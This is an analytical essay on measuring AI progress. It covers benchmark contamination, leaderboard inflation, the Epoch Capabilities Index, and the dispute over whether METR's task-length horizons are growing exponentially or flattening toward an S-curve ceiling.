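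These two cases do not refute the estimate of one very large jump in 50 records. Both tests attracted attention because their scores rose so fast, and a few such cases should turn up among hundreds of benchmarks even if the estimate is right. Checking it would require every record on a large sample of benchmarks since 2021. The two cases do suggest that the model fits poorly when designers deliberately make a test that current systems fail. The design of such a test can contribute to a steep climb, just as test design can contribute to a plateau. If most questions need the same missing skill, scores can stay near zero and then rise quickly once models acquire it.

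### When scores rise faster than ability

Scores can also rise because models or their developers have become familiar with the test. In the simplest case, the questions and answers leak into the training data. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of similar problems without seeing the real ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened with the two previous versions of the test, intentionally or not. The puzzles in those versions are coloured grids that the model receives as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt named neither the test nor the colour each number stood for.

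This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC puzzles, but it does not show how many points the model gained as a result. It also helps explain why keeping test puzzles hidden may offer little protection. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, training on the public ones helps a model almost as much as seeing the hidden ones.

Hand-built software around a model can have the same effect. The foundation hired researchers to write such software after seeing three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tried it on the others. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the model throughout, the software raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. A chart of the first game alone would have shown a large gain that did not carry over to the second.

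#### Choosing the best score

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. Unlike test scores, the ratings have no fixed maximum, but companies can still inflate them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

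To see how much this could raise a rating, Singh's group secretly submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 20 points too high. The gain is larger if the versions differ. Two versions of a bigger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, received ratings 38 points apart.

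The group also simulated the practice and found that the published rating rose with the number of versions tested. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Companies whose models appear more often on the site also collect more of its questions, which they can use for training. Singh's group trained one model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their experiment with identical models is easy to check, and its result is what one would expect from the site's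 margins of error.

Inflated ratings do not necessarily exaggerate the rate of progress. If private testing always inflated every company's ratings by 20 points, the ratings would be too high but the trend would be correct. The trend becomes misleading when companies start testing more versions than before, or train more heavily on the site's questions.

#### Old tests and fresh ones

The most direct way to detect such inflation is to give the same models a new test of the same skill. Hochlehnert's group did this with the following year's mathematics competition, and scores dropped. The drop was more dramatic on a cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian technology site, reports that it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which the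 model could have read about during training.

Those 61 points are at best an upper limit on the effect of familiarity, because the new version may also be harder. To separate familiarity from difficulty, researchers would need to show that people, or models trained before the old vulnerabilities became public, do equally well on both versions. To measure familiarity's effect on the pace of progress, they would also have to run several generations of models on both. If old and new models' scores all fell by about the same amount in log-odds, the trend would still hold.

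FrontierMath allows a partial check of this kind, because OpenAI paid for the test and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were withheld ones. After the June revision, 41 problems remained, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one. Even if all seven deleted problems were withheld ones, 13 of those remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more of the problems, leaked solutions can't explain most of the rise.

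## Combined capability indexes and tests for a change of pace

A single test covers only a limited range of ability, so measuring progress over a long period requires putting several tests, from easy to very hard, on one scale. Schools face the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. They solve it with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

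In the two-parameter version, the expected score on a test is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The test's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker scores 50%. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply scores rise with ability around that point. A test with high discrimination separates models of similar ability well, but only when their abilities are close to b.

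Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a discrimination of 0.2, and an older model scores 88% on it. The log-odds of 88% are about 2, so rearranging the formula gives the model's ability:

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a = 130 + 2 / 0.2 = 140

The older model also takes a harder test, with a discrimination of 0.1, and scores 27%. The log-odds are about −1, so the harder test must have a difficulty of 140 + 1/0.1 = 150. A newer model takes only the harder test and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 150 + 1/0.1 = 160. It would have scored 99.8% on the easy test, too close to 100% to measure its ability precisely. Because the older model took both tests, they can be placed on the same scale, which can then continue after the easy test saturates.

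The example treats the discriminations as known, but researchers normally have to estimate them too. To do that, they need scores from several models of different ability on each test, and enough models scored on more than one test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three colleagues applied this method to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models, funded the work.

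The paper treats each benchmark as a single item and uses its average score, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

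The method does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all while halving the discriminations. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

Two real benchmarks show why the conversion matters for judging speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, for ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. But ARC-AGI has a discrimination of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A chart of raw scores would make progress look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, although the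 gain in ability is the same.

### Looking for a change of pace

Ho and Denain's group also looked for a change in the trend of the best models' ability and found one in April 2024, after which ability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. When they tested the procedure on simulated histories with perfectly steady progress, they found a speed-up in 38% of them on average, so the result from the real data was only weak evidence of a speed-up.

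Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a similar 90% acceleration to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration, dated to October 2024, in the time horizons published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, was a more careful test. Its four measures were:

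- The ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.
- A mathematics index, which applies item response theory to individual questions from FrontierMath, the hardest level of the MATH collection and several sets of competition problems.
- An index built in a similar way from the second version of WeirdML.

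The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Shape | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | One straight line | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Yes, if the line for reasoning models is flatter |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen by the program | Yes, if the later line is flatter |
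| Log-augmented linear | Steepens, but only slowly | No |
| Quadratic | Steepens by the same amount each year | No |
| Power law | Steepens in proportion to a power of time | No |
| Exponential | Steepens by the same percentage each year | No |
| Hyperbolic | Rises to infinity at a finite date | No |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which begins by fitting a curve to early data only. For the ECI, this meant data up to June 2024. The researchers compared the curve's predictions with later results, added one more observation to the early data, and repeated the process until they had used all the data.

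They measured the typical error of the predictions as

RMSE = √(Σ(actual − predicted)² / n)

where n is the number of predictions. If a curve predicts scores of 150, 152 and 155 for the next three models and they actually score 151, 154 and 153, the errors are 1, 2 and −2, and the RMSE is √(9/3), or about 1.7 points. The researchers calculated errors over five periods, from the next release alone to a full year, but decided beforehand to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. That is long enough to be a real forecast and short enough for the few years of data available.

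Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best capability available on each day, either as steps or as a smooth line between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

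#### Three measures sped up

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a jump in ability, and their trend was then roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the study supports an acceleration but does not establish its exact form.

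The split benefits somewhat from hindsight. By 2026, researchers already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point, and therefore which two groups of models to separate. The split also cannot identify what caused the change, because over the same few months developers began both training models more heavily with reinforcement learning and letting them use more computing power to answer each question.

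WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line best predicted progress. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace. Either way, ability on WeirdML was still rising steadily.

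#### Slowdowns the test could miss

None of the eight candidate curves flattened gradually, and the slowest-growing was a single straight line, so an S-shaped curve could not have been chosen as the best fit. The two candidates made of separate lines each allowed only one change of slope. If progress sped up in 2024 and slowed in early 2026, the piecewise curve could not fit both changes, and the reasoning split would average the faster and slower periods of reasoning models into one line.

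The study is therefore good evidence that progress on three measures was faster after reasoning models arrived than before, but weaker evidence that the faster pace had lasted until the spring of 2026.

Newer ECI data allow a simple check on the second point. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The pace was 14.8 points a year up to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year after it. The scores are uncertain, and the 90% intervals for o1-mini and Fable 5 allow a pace of about 13 to 19 points a year in the earlier period and 11 to 19 in the later one. A moderate slowdown could therefore go unnoticed, though a near-halt could not.

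### Scores up to November 2026

In the same analysis, the trend for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024 is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models and others without reasoning. The analysis also shows that a short pause can easily look like a plateau. Developers released 20 more models in the dataset between Fable 5's release on 9 June and mid-August, and none beat Fable 5's score. By 1 September, the record was almost three points below the trend line.

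The pause soon ended. By 23 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Later that month, Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

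The September trend line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score is six points above the line and at the very top of the interval.

Some of that lead may come from changes in the data. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can move the scores of older models. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by late October the scores had risen to 169 and 166. If scores near the top have drifted upwards by two or three points since September, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above the old trend line, well within the range Epoch AI expected.

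These data can't show whether progress had stalled when Hutson's report appeared in 2020. Epoch AI's September analysis starts with models released in 2023, and even the longer series in its April report begins in 2022.

### What a point on the index means

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a trade-off in combining many benchmarks. The ECI covers more of them than METR's measure, but its scores are harder to interpret because an ECI point, unlike an hour, has no meaning outside the index.

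Lewis's objection that AI capability has no "good y-axis" applies to the ECI too. The index relies on the assumption, built into log-odds, that a rise from 27% to 50% on a test is the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way.

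He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in itself. He sees a larger problem in that even a perfect scale of success on mathematics questions would not measure mathematical ability. If all benchmarks had the same discrimination, a one-point gain would change the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every test. That would give the points a clear meaning, but only as a measure of success on test questions.

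Epoch AI agrees in its *FAQ* that a score means nothing by itself and that the scale is arbitrary, but maintains that differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should indicate faster progress. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every four months, so linear growth in the index would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

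Lewis rejects this defence because the data do not show that the two ten-point gains are equally impressive. But the order of the models depends much less on the choice of scale. Lewis accepts that a model that scores higher on a reasonable test is probably better at the underlying skill, even if the size of the difference is unknown. The run of new records through November 2026 is therefore good evidence that the best models had not stopped improving at the kinds of task in the index, though it is harder to tell whether they were improving more slowly.

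### When benchmarks follow the models

Benchmark designers usually aim for tests that separate the best current models. Epoch AI also looks for unsaturated benchmarks, as well as diverse, widely used and economically valuable ones. New models therefore influence which tests enter its index.

Lewis argues that this could have produced some or all of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks that suit them best. If the index began to weight those skills more heavily just as models became good at them, scores would rise faster even if a balanced measure of ability did not.

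A shift of this kind should also make the new benchmarks appear more discriminating, and he finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 when he removes a part of the fitting procedure that pulls the discrimination values towards each other. WeirdML, which did not accelerate, has low discrimination, as we would expect if his explanation is right. He also thinks METR's tasks have a similar join between easier and harder sets, which could change the slope of the trend in time horizons at about the same date.

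None of this is conclusive, as Lewis acknowledges. The newer benchmarks might have higher discrimination only because their questions are closer together in difficulty. WeirdML is a single test, and Epoch AI's explanation for it is also plausible. But if Lewis is right, the agreement between the three accelerating measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of them also share data, since FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

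The result does not seem to depend on Epoch AI's exact selection of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. Between March 2024 and October 2026, the best score rose by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the paper's index and 1.16 on the ECI. However, both indexes could still be weighted towards the subjects that benchmark designers preferred in those years.

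Developers can also optimise models for the benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running many tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. It acknowledges that the index can still overstate the ability of models optimised for the benchmarks.

### One number for many skills

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks behind the ECI cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model takes several steps on its own. But Ho and Denain's group thought their own collection was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Combining the results into one number works fairly well if models that are good at one skill are usually good at the others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single ability estimate accounted for about 81% of the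 variation between models.

Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and Google's Gemini models did so on one that involved images. An earlier analysis at Epoch AI found that two factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores. One was general ability, and the other, called "Claudiness", was a tendency to be strong at programming but weak at mathematics and vision.

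Indexes for each subject show similar differences. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on a software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company that shifts effort from programming to mathematics could therefore raise or lower its overall score, depending on how many benchmarks cover each subject, even if its models keep improving at the same rate.

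*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides ability into four parts: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic skills, and performance on older question-answering tests. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had overtaken every group of people in the comparison, though the paper cautions that this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. On fluid intelligence, they had probably overtaken average people but not experts. This division is uncertain because four of the ten fitting runs settled on a different solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking people by months or even years.

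An overall index can keep rising while some of its parts stall, if other parts improve fast enough. It can also stall even though a skill is improving rapidly, if few benchmarks test that skill.

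## The dispute over S-curves in task-length data

METR's time horizons, which measure ability in hours of human work instead of index points, have become some of the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Critics have used the same data to argue for a plateau. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, had already passed. If they are right, the best AI systems are approaching a plateau, at least on software tasks.

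### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first timed people on about 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking out the script from a list of four files. Longer ones include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours).

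The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and on the longer tasks they could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa's group describe the decline with a logistic curve:

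p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and β determines how sharply success falls with length. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, a model succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa's group found a similar spread in real models, whose horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

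The method resembles item response theory, but it takes the difficulty of each task from human timings instead of estimating it from the models' scores. A horizon therefore describes how hard a task is rather than the time an AI system needs. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

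The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line:

ln h = a + b × date

doubling time = ln 2 / b

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The trend line through these and the models in between doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa's group are more confident in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon, because much of the error is common to all models. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope.

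The exponential trend also held when older models were added. Kwa's group first measured it on models from 2023 onwards, using tasks of at least a minute. They then wrote 66 shorter tasks so they could include models back to 2019. In an early version of their paper, the doubling time was 191 days for the recent models and 212 days for the whole period.

### Doubling times since 2025

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the old and new suites.

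| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and about 17-fold with a doubling time of 89 days. The top row of the new-suite column uses old estimates for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest.

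In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter when the fit leaves out older models, whereas an approaching ceiling would make it longer. The difference between the columns shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models had not changed.

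Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year, in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. January's figure was shorter, at 89 days, but it came from different tasks, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

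Progress could stall on messy work even if the overall trend is upward. To check, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a need to coordinate in real time. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. No task scored above eight out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. These results therefore show no plateau on moderately messy work, but they don't cover the messiest work.

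### Two models of a plateau

Ge and colleagues used METR's data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. Their simpler model is a single S-curve:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, d is the release date and d₀ is the inflection point. The best fit put d₀ at 6 June 2025. By their account, METR had considered an S-curve in an appendix and set it aside because its inflection point was far in the future.

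An S-curve reaches half its ceiling, K, at the inflection point, so the date of that point implies a rough value for K. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The curve must have stood at roughly 100 minutes between those dates, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes.

Their second model separates the ability of the underlying language model from the extra ability it gains by reasoning:

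h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a separate S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason at length. Ge's group suggest that base ability grew exponentially while developers trained ever larger models on more data, then levelled off because further growth cost too much. From late 2024, gains in reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted curves have their inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

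Neither date rests on much direct evidence. Nearly all the models in the data from December 2024 onwards could reason, so the horizons contain little information about how base ability alone was changing by then. The inflection point for reasoning lies more than six months after the newest model in the data, so it is an extrapolation.

Ge's group support the idea with a theorem about products of S-curves. They assume that ability is the product of several technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced. At first all the technologies grow exponentially, and their growth rates add up. As each one levels off, the total growth rate falls by that technology's share, and after the last inflection point the product is nearly flat. A series of separate inventions can therefore look like a single long exponential until there are no more inventions.

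Under the theorem, percentage growth can only slow down, but METR's doubling times have become shorter. Growth in the fitted model can speed up, because its reasoning term starts near zero and then rises quickly, adding to the growth rate.

The main disagreement is about future breakthroughs. Extrapolating METR's trend line assumes that inventions as important as reasoning will keep arriving about as often as they have so far. Ge's group point out that nothing guarantees this, and that their own model assumes the opposite because it includes no third technology. They leave the question to experts in the field because it can't be answered from the task-length data alone.

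The paper's goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. It calls continued exponential growth plausible, but its abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term.

### How well the curves fit

Ge's group compared the curves by mean squared error, which is the square of the typical error in minutes.

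| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge's group themselves call the comparison unfair, although the S-curves seem to have much lower error. They chose the single S-curve to minimize the same error that the comparison uses, but fitted the three combined models to success on individual tasks. METR fitted its line to logarithms.

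The model in the bottom row reduces to a plain exponential like METR's when its reasoning term is close to zero. It could therefore have matched or beaten METR's error of 340 if Ge's group had fitted it to minimise error in minutes. Its error of 2,875 is due at least as much to the fitting method as to the shape of the curve.

Squared errors in minutes also give the newest models nearly all the weight. If a curve gives the first version of GPT-4 a horizon of 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4, that adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 299. Using logarithms of the horizons instead would make the twofold error count about 53 times as much as the 10% error.

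As a result, the single S-curve can fit recent models closely and older ones very badly. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that matches GPT-4o's measured horizon (9.2 minutes in May 2024) would give the first GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, roughly a fifteenth of its measured value. It would give GPT-2 about a fifth of a millisecond, compared with a measured two seconds. If the single curve is meant to describe only the latest wave of progress, as Ge's group could argue, its close fit rests on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025.

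The uncertainty in those models' horizons is also much larger than the typical error of five minutes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. Part of that uncertainty is common to all models and would not change the curve's shape, but the rest could easily exceed the 13-minute difference between the single S-curve and METR's exponential.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

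Far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to the exponential curve

E = K × e^(r(d − d₀))

Dividing the formula for the S-curve by this one gives h / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(d − d₀))), which is the same as 1 − h/K. The gap between the two curves is therefore

(E − h) / E = h / K

The S-curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

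A 5% gap between an S-curve and its exponential is much too small to see in METR's data. GPT-5's horizon on the old suite was 138 minutes, with a 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes, or about a factor of two either way. An S-curve doesn't fall to half of its exponential until the inflection point, so a slowdown would hardly be visible in a single model's horizon before then, though it could show up somewhat earlier in a long series of models. A curve at 5% of its ceiling is still about 4.2 doublings of the exponential away from that point, or about two and a half years at seven months per doubling.

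METR gives a similar reason for not using an S-curve. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different" estimates of the ceiling. Both sides therefore agree that early data cannot determine the ceiling, and both draw reasonable conclusions from this. METR concludes that estimating the ceiling is of little use, while Ge's group concludes that it is unsafe to assume the ceiling is far away.

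METR also says it has seen no evidence of slowing. This counts against the claim that the inflection point passed in June 2025. An S-curve's percentage growth rate is r × (1 − h/K), which falls to half its early value by the inflection point, so the doubling time should already be twice as long. The lack of slowing would not rule out a ceiling, because an exponential and an S-curve look much the same until growth nears the inflection point.

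The same formula shows that percentage growth on an S-curve falls from the beginning. Plotted in minutes, the curve steepens until June 2025 and then flattens, but on a logarithmic scale it flattens from the start and has no inflection point. Lewis's objection to claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall applies here too, because the date when flattening begins depends on the scale. The ceiling does not depend on the scale, because a horizon that never exceeds 200 minutes eventually levels off in any unit.

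### Testing the predicted ceiling

A ceiling of 200 minutes leaves room for only one more doubling after June 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, had already passed that ceiling when the paper appeared, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same older task suite. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes 200, so that result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

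Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is above the 200-minute ceiling, but a direct comparison is unfair because METR measured this horizon on the new suite, where recent models tend to score higher.

Comparing ratios removes much of the problem, because if the new suite lengthens all recent horizons by a similar factor, the growth from one model to the next stays about the same. The table compares the growth that the ceiling would allow with the growth METR measured. The ranges come from the interval for Opus 4.6, with the earlier model's horizon taken as exact.

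| Earlier model | Old suite | Growth allowed by the ceiling | New suite | Measured growth to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 2.1× | 121 minutes | 6.0× (2.6× to 33×) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 1.4× | 214 minutes | 3.4× (1.5× to 19×) |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | None | 320 minutes | 2.3× (1.0× to 12×) |

In all three rows, measured growth is well above the limit, though the lower end of the range for GPT-5 is only just above it. Exponential trends made better predictions. Opus 4.6 came about ten months after o3, and doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would predict growth of about 3×, 5× and 10× over that period, all within the range in the first row.

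The lengths of the longest tasks are the weakest part of this test. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. If the estimates were twice the true lengths, Opus 4.6's horizon might be closer to six hours. That would still be above a ceiling of 200 minutes, but the lower end of the horizon's interval would fall below 200 minutes. The evidence against the ceiling is good, but it depends on those estimates being roughly right.

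Forecasters who expected growth to continue were also too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

This does not rule out S-curves in general. An S-curve refitted to newer horizons can have a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and it would again be hard to tell from an exponential. The single S-curve was easy to test because its ceiling was so close to the existing data.

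#### The later forecast

The forecast that separates base ability from reasoning is harder to test, because it hardly differs from METR's until July 2026. The reasoning term can at most double after its inflection point on 6 June. Base ability should have little growth left, since it will be 18 months past its inflection point by then. The model therefore allows roughly one more doubling of task length, over a long period.

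At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about 2.9-fold between that date and METR's update of 20 November. Under the model, they would have at most about doubled, but horizon estimates for individual AI systems are too uncertain to distinguish the two reliably. METR's November finding that horizons were still growing exponentially is evidence against the forecast, but it came too early to refute it.

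The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests the same conclusion. Even after allowing for changes in the index, its highest score rose between June and November by the equivalent of nearly two doublings of the time horizon. This assumes that the relationship between index scores and time horizons at the index's launch still held a year later.

### How far to trust the horizons

Both sides take METR's horizons as given. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, re-examined how METR calculates them. METR's logistic curve treats every doubling of a task's length as an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaces that assumption with a flexible curve f, estimated from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks:

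ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

A higher α means a more capable system. METR's method in effect treats f as a straight line. The estimated curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

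Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves by splitting the data into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. Their curves gave more accurate probabilities of success than METR's. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their calculations do not use release dates.

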